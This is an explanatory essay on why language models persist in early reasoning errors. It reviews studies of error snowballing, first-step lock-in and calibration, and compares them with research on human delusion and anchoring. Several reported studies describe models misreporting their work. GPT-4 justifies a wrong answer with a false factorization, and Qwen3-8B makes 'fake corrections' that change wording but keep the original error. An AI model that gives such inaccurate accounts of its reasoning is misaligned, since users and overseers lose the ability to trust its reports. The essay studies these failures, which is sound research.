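Once the pharmacist's model has written "two tablets every day for 84 days", the most likely next line is "168 tablets". The model could still write "wait, the prescription says every other day", but the mistaken line stays in the context and continues to influence what follows.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave an early demonstration. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a large number is prime. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "yes" or "no" before working through the problem. When the answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745 (which is 9685). When asked in a separate conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it said no.

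ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when given them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models often had the knowledge to avoid these claims but produced them because they were consistent with the opening word. The percentages may overstate how often the models had that knowledge, because the correct response to a false claim was "no", and a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well. Telling the models to think step by step greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a claim that it would reject separately.

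Modern reasoning models write their working before the answer, so they no longer have to commit to an answer with the first word, but their first line of reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 64 traces for each of 60 competition maths questions from two small reasoning models. They split each trace wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", so a "first step" in this study is the model's whole first attempt, which can be long. They then cut each trace off after that attempt and had the model answer immediately. Final answers from the full traces were on average 40% less accurate when this early answer was wrong than when it was right. The correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60.

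A hard question could cause both a bad first step and a wrong final answer, although the drop also appeared among questions of similar difficulty. To test the first step's influence more directly, Liao and colleagues took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working.

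| Model | Accuracy after correct first step | Accuracy after altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The models wrote about as much after an altered step as after a correct one, so they had plenty of room to find the mistake. Still, a polished solution with one wrong number is probably more persuasive than most natural errors. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of questions with faulty first steps. The largest drop among eight models was only 11.4%. The first step matters, but how much depends on the models and on how the researchers introduce the error.

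#### When the wrong answer takes the lead

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, measured when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. They gave the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about images and kept the reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. They computed the probability of each option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead on average, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong one. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead until the end.

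These averages make the process look more uniform than it was. The wrong option took a permanent lead by the halfway point in 33.8% of the errors, and later in the rest. To test the image's influence, Pan and colleagues replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how much each option's probability changed. The real image supported the right option more strongly at the end of the trace than at the start, but the wrong option still led, evidently because the written reasoning outweighed the image.

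Commitment is a normal part of reasoning and often leads to the right answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically switch from changeable guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found a later switch on arithmetic problems that involve carrying digits, where the answer a model would have given if interrupted usually became stably correct only near the end. According to the same paper, researchers can sometimes read the eventual answer from a model's activations before the model would give it, which makes commitment look earlier than it is.

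A model that commits to an error in one trace will not necessarily repeat it in others. Liao and colleagues excluded questions that a model got right in all 64 traces or wrong in all 64. Each of the remaining 37 or 38 questions had both correct and incorrect traces, so a monitor that compared enough samples would have found disagreement. An error is more likely to recur in every sample if the training data or the prompt strongly favours one wrong idea.

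### Why later steps support the error

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes two points at which a model's existing leaning towards an answer can affect the result. Given a question Q, the probability of reasoning R and answer A together is P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R). The leaning can change the first factor, so that the model writes reasoning that favours its preferred answer, or the second, so that it gives that answer even when the reasoning supports a different one.

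Both seem to happen in the failures that Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *TuringSpace*. They had models solve visual puzzles on a screen, then examined 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models whose full reasoning was available (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B). Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the wrong belief that caused each failure, such as a misreading of the picture, and recorded how the reasoning dealt with it. One of the researchers checked 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels.

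In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, when the median attempt had used 18% of its reasoning tokens. The models questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but switched to the correct one in only 6.5%, nearly always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

In 58 attempts, a model's reasoning reached all or most of the correct solution, with an observation or calculation to support it. In 36 of these, the model then went back to its original belief. One model worked out where a falling block would land and stated the answer, but submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

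Ding and colleagues counted three behaviours that kept wrong beliefs in place. The models invented details of what was on the screen, relied on imagined experience of how "such puzzles" usually work, and submitted answers they were unsure of, expecting feedback and another try.

| Behaviour | All 293 failures | 36 that found and rejected the solution | 31 that never questioned the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
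| Invented an observation | 74% | 86% | 55% |
| Relied on imagined experience | 66% | 89% | 16% |
| Submitted while unsure | 55% | 81% | 32% |

"Invented" here does not imply an intention to mislead. The model may have generated the detail because it fitted the preceding text.

Ding and colleagues studied only failed attempts, so the 6.5% figure leaves out every case in which a model noticed its mistake and went on to solve the puzzle. The true rate at which models correct themselves could be much higher. Invented observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. But longer attempts have more places for an invention to occur, so this doesn't show that models invent at a higher rate in longer attempts. Most of the attempts contain some doubt, so many are not fully coherent errors, but they show how a wrong belief can survive doubt.

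#### Errors that produce other errors

Later steps can also reuse a mistake without arguing for it. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used language models to find the errors in reasoning traces and judge which earlier error had caused each one. They arranged the errors in trees, with an original error at each root and its consequences below. Correcting a root error considerably slowed the appearance of new errors, even when the root had already produced others, while correcting one of its consequences did little to stop them. In the pharmacy example, correcting only "168 tablets" would leave "every day" in place to spoil the next calculation.

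Reasoning models often finish one solution and then try others, which ought to expose an early mistake. Jiang and colleagues compared first solutions with later ones for five models on two difficult tests, and found that later attempts corrected a wrong first solution only about 1% to 8% of the time. On both tests, every model went from a right first solution to a wrong answer more often than the reverse. *First Try Matters* (2025) also found that models rarely corrected themselves. Most passages in which models reflected on an answer confirmed it, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

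A language model can keep reasoning from an error even after being told about it. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made a mistake early in its reasoning. While the model was still on its first solution, it corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases, it made what the researchers call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing to reason from the original error. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving under 5% for real corrections.

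*Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on a number puzzle after giving them a wrong draft solution, and counted only the cases in which the model correctly judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without one.

Mistakes earlier in a conversation can have the same influence as mistakes earlier in a trace. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers inserted errors into a model's previous turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models without extended reasoning were no less susceptible. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models become more confident after seeing an answer in the conversation, even a wrong one. The researchers picked the wrong answers at random from the options, so the effect does not depend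 on the model already favouring them. A mistake in the prompt can therefore make samples agree when they would otherwise have disagreed.

Models recover more often in some settings. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied AI agents, which take actions and see the results. Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors without help, and from 76% when the later error was the same type as the first. An agent that tries to open a missing file gets an error message, but the model in the pharmacy trace would have to reread the question to find anything that contradicts "every day." This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that the few corrections nearly always followed a visible failure.

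### Whether longer reasoning helps

If early text shapes later text, more reasoning might raise a model's confidence in its first idea without making that idea more likely to be right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) formalises this as the hypothesis lock-in model. In it, a language model draws an initial hypothesis, generates reasoning that depends on that hypothesis, and then states an answer and a confidence based on everything it has written. Each new step is likely to agree with the hypothesis, so the text looks increasingly consistent and confidence rises. Accuracy stays the same because the initial draw fixed it.

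Suppose the first hypothesis is right 70% of the time. A model with an average confidence of 70% after a short trace is well calibrated. If a longer trace raises its confidence to 95%, the model is overconfident by 25 points. This conclusion follows from the assumption that the model never changes its hypothesis, though Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes do.

The experiment tested the idea on 47 trick questions, including counting problems and syllogisms, with two Llama models and three runs per question. The prompts asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a structured solution, or a thorough solution that tried several approaches. The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero means that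 average confidence matches accuracy in every group.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with two or three sentences, 0.050 with a structured solution and 0.015 with a thorough one. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that the model commits to a wrong idea after a little reasoning and sometimes abandons it after a lot. In their example of such commitment, the model got a syllogism wrong with complete confidence both without reasoning and with a few sentences of it.

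This is weak evidence. Only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) were usable. The researchers discarded answers without a clear numerical confidence, so the unusable responses may have been disproportionately uncertain. They also tested the larger Llama model only without reasoning, and they do not claim statistical significance.

The calibration figures also conflict with one another. With thorough reasoning, the 8B model's average confidence was 0.245 higher than its accuracy, yet its reported expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.015. ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap when both come from the same answers, because overconfidence and underconfidence in different groups of answers can cancel in the overall gap but not in ECE. The accuracy and overall gap are easier to interpret, and both improved with longer reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with thorough reasoning,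 and the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.25.

#### Evidence from other models

Most other studies also find that reasoning improves calibration, or at least does not harm it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' confidence estimates became more accurate as the trace progressed. When the researchers removed parts of the reasoning, they found that most of the benefit came from considering alternatives and backtracking. Models without reasoning training showed no such improvement by default, but they did benefit when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning. This suggests that longer reasoning helps when the extra text considers other possibilities, which lock-in would prevent.

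*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested questions with several valid answers. Longer reasoning was associated with better accuracy and lower confidence, whereas the lock-in model predicts higher confidence. Models using short chains stayed confident as the tasks got harder, even though they found fewer of the answers. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship between length and confidence. Most effects were near zero, and their direction varied between models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models than in others.

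Extended thinking may also make models more willing to revise a belief. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that supported or contradicted their earlier conclusions. The models showed significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but turning on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

The clearest exception comes from *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Confidence was often better calibrated afterwards, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. Lock-in could explain this, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model had settled on its wrong answers early.

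Better average calibration can hide persistent, confident errors, much as the lower error rates of larger models hide the self-consistent errors that remain. Xu and colleagues found some support for this when they asked models to reconsider their answers. The models were much more likely to keep their high-confidence errors than their other errors.

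## What human delusions share with confident model errors

The confident errors that models repeat when asked to reconsider resemble delusions, which people hold with conviction despite strong evidence against them. Research on delusion is useful here because it separates the origin of a false idea from its persistence. The resemblance is partial, because a model's confidence score is not a conviction and a model that repeats an error has not necessarily resisted evidence against it.

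### What psychiatrists mean by delusion

The standard definition of a delusion comes from the glossary of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. It is a false belief, based on a faulty inference about the external world, that a person firmly holds despite what almost everyone else believes and obvious proof that it is wrong. Beliefs that are normal in the person's culture, such as religious doctrines, do not count.

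Nearly every part of this definition has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) lists several objections from the psychologist Max Coltheart, including that a delusion might be true. A man could believe for no good reason that his wife is unfaithful and happen to be right. Some delusions are not about the external world, such as the belief that someone else has inserted thoughts into one's mind. Other critics object that the definition omits distress and disrupted functioning. The DSM's fifth edition keeps the glossary entry, but its section on schizophrenia describes delusions as fixed beliefs that conflicting evidence does not change, and no longer requires them to be false.

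Being certain and wrong is therefore not enough to make someone deluded. Someone who confidently dials a wrong number, reaches a stranger and looks the number up again is not deluded. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) describes much stronger resistance to evidence. One young woman with Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead or disembodied, agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk and that she was doing both, but still believed she was dead. Another woman believed that a man loved her and planned to propose, even after he told her by phone that he didn't love her and could barely remember her.

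### The impostor in the family

Theories of delusion often start from Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced a partner or relative. According to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, the most influential account assumes that people recognise faces by two routes, one conscious and one emotional. Some people with brain damage can't consciously recognise familiar faces, but seeing one still causes a small, measurable change in their skin conductance. People with Capgras delusion show roughly the reverse pattern. They can see that the face looks like their relative's, but their bodies react no more strongly to it than to a stranger's.

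The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that delusions are hypotheses that normal reasoning produces to explain abnormal experiences. For example, a man might see a woman who looks exactly like his wife but doesn't feel like her. On Maher's view, he reasons normally from this faulty experience when he concludes that she is someone else.

If Maher were right, everyone with the same experience should develop the delusion. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe the main counterexample, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. These patients also lack the stronger bodily response to familiar faces, but they don't believe in impostors. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* makes a similar point about people with phantom limbs or tinnitus, who have equally compelling abnormal experiences but easily reject bizarre explanations of them.

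Coltheart, Robyn Langdon, Ryan McKay and others therefore proposed that delusions have two causes. The first, such as the missing response to a face, explains the delusion's content. The second explains why the person accepts the idea or fails to give it up. The argument assumes that people with similar bodily responses have similar experiences, which is hard to verify. Some researchers still defend Maher's view, arguing that people with delusions reason within the normal range.

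Supporters of the two-factor theory disagree about when reasoning goes wrong. Coltheart and colleagues argued in 2010 that it is rational to adopt the impostor hypothesis, because it explains the experience so well, but irrational to keep it as evidence against it accumulates. McKay replied that adopting it is already irrational. The dispute turns on Bayes' rule, which in this case is

odds of an impostor after the experience = odds before × (probability of the experience if she is an impostor ÷ probability if she is not)

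Suppose the man initially puts the odds of an impostor at one to a million, and the missing feeling is a thousand times more likely with an impostor than with his wife. After he takes the missing feeling into account, the odds are still only one to a thousand. If he ignored the initial implausibility and started from even odds, he would end up at a thousand to one in favour of an impostor. McKay's second factor is a bias of this kind, which gives too much weight to how well a hypothesis fits the experience and too little to how plausible it was beforehand. McKay also argues that a general reluctance to change beliefs can't have been present from the start, since it would have stopped the man from adopting such a strange idea.

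Prediction-error theories instead trace delusions to a fault in learning. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a brain-imaging study of people learning which foods caused allergic reactions. In healthy people, a region of the right prefrontal cortex responded much more when a prediction failed than when it succeeded. The difference was smaller in people with delusions, as if expected events also surprised them. A person who finds ordinary events surprising may look for hidden meanings in things like the colours of the doors on a street.

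### The beads task

Psychologists often use the beads task to test whether people with delusions need less evidence than others to make a decision. A researcher shows the participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The researcher then hides the jars and presents beads one at a time, supposedly drawn from one of the jars but really in a fixed order. Participants can see as many beads as they like before deciding which jar the beads came from. Researchers say that those who decide after one or two beads are "jumping to conclusions".

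Deciding after one or two beads is hasty compared with what most people do, but not clearly irrational. If both jars are equally likely at first, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely, and a second raises this to 97% (0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²)).

Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias*, combined the results of 55 studies. People with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions, asked for 1.4 to 1.7 fewer beads on average than healthy people and people with other mental health problems. The difference from healthy people was 0.53 standard deviations, a moderate effect. About 29% of healthy participants decided after one or two beads, compared with 48% to 60% of those with psychosis.

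The link with delusions themselves was weaker. Among people with psychosis, Dudley and colleagues found that those with current delusions asked for only 0.6 fewer beads than those without. People who jumped to conclusions had 1.52 times the odds of having delusions. The number of beads was almost uncorrelated with the severity of delusions (−0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero).

Later reviews disagree about the link between jumping to conclusions and delusions. *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) found that people with schizophrenia jumped to conclusions more if they currently had delusions, while those without current delusions did so no more than healthy people. This suggests that jumping to conclusions accompanies delusions, not schizophrenia in general. But *Jumping to conclusions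 and delusional ideation* (2025), which covered 42 studies and 7,604 people, found no meaningful relationship between jumping to conclusions and scores on questionnaires about delusion-like ideas. People with current delusions did jump to conclusions more than the general population, but those among them with higher scores did not decide more hastily.

Intelligence and attention may explain part of the effect. In *Data Gathering Bias*, participants who jumped to conclusions had an average IQ of 94.8, against 106.2 for the others, but people in their first episode of psychosis still differed from healthy people after the researchers controlled for IQ. In *Delusion-like beliefs and data quality*, Sulik, Ross and colleagues examined carelessness in an online study of 1,002 members of the public. Someone who clicks through a survey at random will decide early and agree with some odd statements,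 which creates a correlation between the two. When the researchers removed 82 careless participants, many of the links between reasoning biases and delusion-like beliefs shrank sharply or disappeared.

Many healthy people jump to conclusions, and roughly half of people with psychosis don't, so hasty decisions are at most a small part of the explanation for delusions. A model that commits to an answer early is therefore not showing a known cause of delusion.

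### Evidence against a first impression

A second group of experiments is closer to the DSM's idea of a fixed belief, because it tests whether people change their minds. In a task that measures bias against disconfirmatory evidence, participants rate how plausible several interpretations of a situation are, then rate them again as they learn more. For example, they might first read that a man is running out of a bank with a bag, which makes robbery seem plausible. They then read that a bus is pulling away and that the man is waving at the driver. Someone with the bias still rates robbery as likely.

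Mclean and colleagues found eight usable studies of this bias, which was greater in people with schizophrenia who currently had delusions than in those who did not. In *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) graded the evidence from 16 meta-analyses. The effects in these comparisons ranged from small-to-medium to medium-to-large, but the evidence was poor or poor to moderate, mostly because the samples were small and the estimates imprecise.

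Samson and colleagues found better evidence that people who are more convinced of their delusions are less flexible about their beliefs in general. But some of the studies measured flexibility by asking people whether they could be mistaken about the delusion itself. Anyone completely convinced of a delusion will say no, so part of the correlation comes from measuring the same thing twice.

People might keep a wrong interpretation because they avoid new information or because they fail to use it. *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy* (Zhao, Deng and Cannon, 2024) tried to distinguish these explanations by showing people blurred pictures of social situations that gradually became clearer, and letting them skip the later versions. People with more delusion-like traits were worse at revising their interpretations but sought information normally. The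 pharmacist's model had the correct prescription in its prompt throughout, so confident model errors could also come from failing to use available information.

### How coherent delusions are

Some delusions are highly coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a woman who believed that aliens had removed her from her body, put an alien in her place, and then begun to replace other people. She believed that only she had the power to know this, which explained why nobody else had noticed. Psychiatrists call such a delusion elaborated, because the person forms further beliefs around it. For example, a woman with Capgras delusion, who believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to her, may also conclude that the impostor plans to harm her.

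Other delusions are circumscribed, meaning they have little effect on the person's other beliefs or conduct. A man may believe that an impostor has replaced his wife but show no concern for his real wife and not try to find her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a woman who claimed in the same interview both that her husband had died and been cremated four years earlier and that he was a patient in her hospital.

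Bortolotti and Miyazono discuss double bookkeeping, in which people's conduct doesn't match the beliefs they report. One man claimed that the nurses were poisoning him but ate the food they gave him. Such cases have led some philosophers to argue that delusions are not beliefs but something closer to imagination. Others reply that ordinary beliefs don't always guide action either, and that many delusions do guide it, as when a man who believed he had a second head tried to shoot it off.

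The phrase "coherent delusion" therefore fits elaborated delusions but not circumscribed ones. Coherent model errors often resemble circumscribed delusions because they conflict with what the same model says elsewhere. GPT-4 supported its answer in one conversation by claiming that 13 was a factor of 9677, but rejected that claim in another. A monitor that reads only the first conversation would not detect the contradiction.

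### "LLM delusions"

Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer a delusion when the model's confidence in it is higher than the model's average confidence in its correct answers. They call wrong answers below that threshold ordinary hallucinations. Their training experiments linked repeated falsehoods to confident errors.

The researchers measured confidence in five ways. Token probability averages the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer. For P(True), they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True". For the last two, the model stated its confidence as a percentage, either with the answer or afterwards. The table gives the share of wrong TriviaQA answers that counted as delusions.

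| Confidence measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 25.5% | 32.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Agreement between samples | 20.1% | 53.2% | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| P(True) | 35.3% | 77.8% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 62.0% | 38.8% | 77.8% | 29.8% |
| Percentage stated afterwards | 69.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 28.1% |

Depending on the measure, delusions make up 23.4% to 71.9% of the largest Qwen model's errors, or 5.8% to 17.8% of all its answers. When delusions are measured by agreement, their share is higher in the larger model of each family, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding about self-consistent errors. But on Natural Questions, Qwen's share by the same measure fell from 31.5% to 21.7% as the model got larger.

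The threshold can also make a useless confidence score look like firm belief. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in nine out of ten correct answers and 50% in the tenth, for an average of 95%. If its confidence in wrong answers follows the same pattern, 90% of them count as delusions, even though its confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right. Something like this may explain why about 92% of Mistral 7B's errors on TriviaQA were delusions by either measure of stated confidence.

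#### Tests of persistence

Xu and colleagues then tested whether delusions are harder to remove than other errors. They wrote six prompts, of varying strictness, that told models to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Under the prompt that produced the most refusals, Llama 3.1 8B declined 40.3% of the TriviaQA questions that had led to delusions and 69.7% of those that had led to other errors. It declined 42.3% of all questions, so it was no more likely to decline a question that had led to a delusion than a question in general.

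Next, they replaced wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know" and trained the models further. When half the training examples were refusals, Llama declined 72.7% of the delusion questions and 91.3% of the others. When nine in ten were refusals, the figures rose to 96.2% and 99.1%, but the model also declined 93.4% of all questions, too many for the fix to be useful.

In the third test, each model received its earlier answer with instructions to revise anything misleading, incomplete or inaccurate, or else reply "I insist". The models changed delusions much less often than other errors.

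These tests show that the confidence scores predict behaviour, but they are weak evidence of anything like delusional resistance. The researchers selected delusions for high confidence, so a model told to refuse when unsure should refuse them less often. A better test would compare delusions with correct answers of equal confidence. If a model kept its delusions and those correct answers equally often, its behaviour would reflect confidence in general rather than a particular resistance to correcting errors. The third test also only asked the models to think again, without giving them new evidence, whereas the woman who believed a man loved her had heard him deny it.

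### Where the comparison breaks down

Human delusions and confident model errors look most alike in their conviction, but this is also where they are hardest to compare. A person's conviction can show in speech, emotion and conduct, even if these sometimes conflict. A model's confidence score is a probability computed from its output or a number that it writes. If the five measures captured the same conviction, they should give similar results, but for Qwen2.5 72B the highest rate is three times the lowest. A high score is still useful for monitoring because it identifies errors that a confidence check will miss, but it is not evidence that the model holds a belief as a person does.

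Models' resistance to evidence resembles that of people with delusions more closely in some settings than in others. In the visual puzzles that Ding and colleagues studied, models sometimes worked out the solution and then went back to their original mistake, much as the woman with Cotard delusion accepted each premise and rejected the conclusion. But models often correct factual errors when given outside information, and a belief that could be corrected this way would hardly count as a clinical delusion. When Xu and colleagues supplied relevant documents, the models' delusions fell by 65–72%, a reduction comparable to that in other errors.

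Repeating an error is also different from maintaining it. Someone with a delusion may remember months of objections and have an answer to each. If a model gives the pharmacist the same wrong answer in ten separate conversations, it has not defended that answer against ten challenges, because each conversation starts with no record of the others. The same tendencies in the model produce the error each time. The model may answer correctly if the question is reworded or isolates one claim.

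Maher's theory is a better parallel for how errors begin. A model trained on repeated falsehoods can produce a confident error while operating normally, just as Maher thought normal reasoning could produce a delusion from an abnormal experience. The parallel is looser for the pharmacist's model, which received a correct prescription and misread it. There is also no good evidence yet for a counterpart to the second factor, a separate checking process that fails. Xu and colleagues varied what the models learned but did not isolate such a process. That would require comparing two models that receive the same misleading input, only one of which continues to accept it, similar to the comparison with brain-damaged patients.

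The social part of the definition of a delusion fits confident model errors less well. The DSM excludes beliefs that are normal in a person's culture, and most people with delusions disagree with nearly everyone around them. A model may make a confident error because many people have written the same false statement. A person who believed that statement would have a common misconception, not a delusion.

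Delusions can also harm the people who have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who abandon their studies, leave their jobs or live in constant fear, and some people with Cotard delusion stop eating. Not all delusions are harmful in this way, since some protect people from painful facts, and losing one can lead to depression. Xu and colleagues measured nothing comparable in models, and when the pharmacist's model is wrong, the harm falls on the patient.

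#### Delusion, hallucination or confabulation

Borrowed psychiatric terms can make the parallel look closer than it is. Xu and colleagues support their distinction between delusions and hallucinations in models with a study of early psychosis, in which delusions returned after recovery more often than hallucinations. But a psychiatric hallucination is a perception without an external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room, and a person can have one with full conviction. In a model, the term refers to a low-confidence wrong answer, so we can learn little about such answers from how often the two psychiatric symptoms return. Calling any stubborn machine error a "delusion" could also encourage people to dismiss what those with delusions say on unrelated subjects, a problem that some philosophers quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warn about.

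The main alternative term is "confabulation". In psychiatry, it means a false account that a person gives sincerely, often to fill a gap in memory or explain something they don't understand. It can occur with delusions, as when a woman claimed that a man was sending her love messages through car licence plates. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described a stroke patient who could not move her left arm but claimed she could clap. He suggested that one side of the brain invents explanations that preserve existing beliefs, while the other normally detects conflicts with reality, and that the stroke had disabled this detection.

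The clinical term "confabulation" suits the false reasons models give for answers they have already produced, such as GPT-4's multiplication of 13 by 745. It doesn't imply an intention to deceive or require the speaker to be certain. But AI researchers also use it more narrowly. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for wrong answers that are arbitrary and change from one sample to the next, which are the errors that semantic entropy can detect. By that definition, an error that a model repeats in every sample is not a confabulation.

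## What human anchoring shares with model reasoning

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, even when they know it is irrelevant. Unlike delusion, it affects most healthy people, and psychologists can produce it at will. People who share an anchor give similar answers, which can look like independent agreement. Language models can behave in much the same way when a prompt contains an irrelevant number.

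### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the result, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% in the group that saw it land on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

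Researchers often measure anchoring by dividing the difference between two groups' median estimates by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel, this anchoring index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6.

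People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. This resembles a model's commitment to its own first step more closely than the wheel experiment does.

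### Adjustment or selective recall

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust, but not far enough. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later suggested that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president might start from 1776, realise this is too early, and settle on a year soon after it.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued in 1997 that an anchor changes what people recall. To decide whether African countries make up more than 65% of UN members, a person considers whether the share could be that high, which brings to mind facts that fit a high figure. Those facts are still the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate.

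Strack and Mussweiler asked people to compare the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate with an anchor and then estimate its width. The anchor had less effect than when both questions were about the same dimension. This result favours selective recall over adjustment as the explanation, because facts about height help little in estimating width, whereas a person could adjust from the same number in either case.

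Epley and Gilovich found evidence of adjustment mainly when people came up with their own anchors. People thinking aloud described moving away from dates they had thought of themselves, such as 1776, but seldom from a number the experimenter had given them. Warnings and payments for accuracy also moved estimates further from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones. Both processes therefore seem to exist, though adjustment isn't limited to self-generated anchors. Joseph Simmons and colleagues found in 2010 that payment also increased adjustment from supplied anchors when people were sure which way to adjust.

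### Coherent arbitrariness

An anchor can shift a whole series of judgments and still leave them consistent with one another. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy one. Those in the top fifth of social security numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so the anchor hardly affected which product they preferred.

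Later experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, and participants heard it before they valued it. The researchers asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked for the lowest payment each person would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 10-cent group wanted an average of 40 cents and the 50-cent group wanted 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in similar proportions, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

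The first price a person gave also set the level for later ones. In a version with longer noises, people who began with 100 seconds wanted $3.78 for 100 seconds and $7.15 for 600 seconds. Those who began with 600 seconds wanted $5.16 for 600 seconds and $2.01 for 100 seconds. Each group's prices are sensible on their own, since they rise with duration, but the two groups put very different prices on the same noises.

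Ariely and colleagues also showed everyone in a group of six to eight people the same anchor, either 10 cents or $1, and then had them bid against one another. Over the nine rounds, bids within almost every group became more similar, but bids in the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed far apart. The bidders' agreement reflected their shared anchor, and learning what the others had bid only strengthened that agreement.

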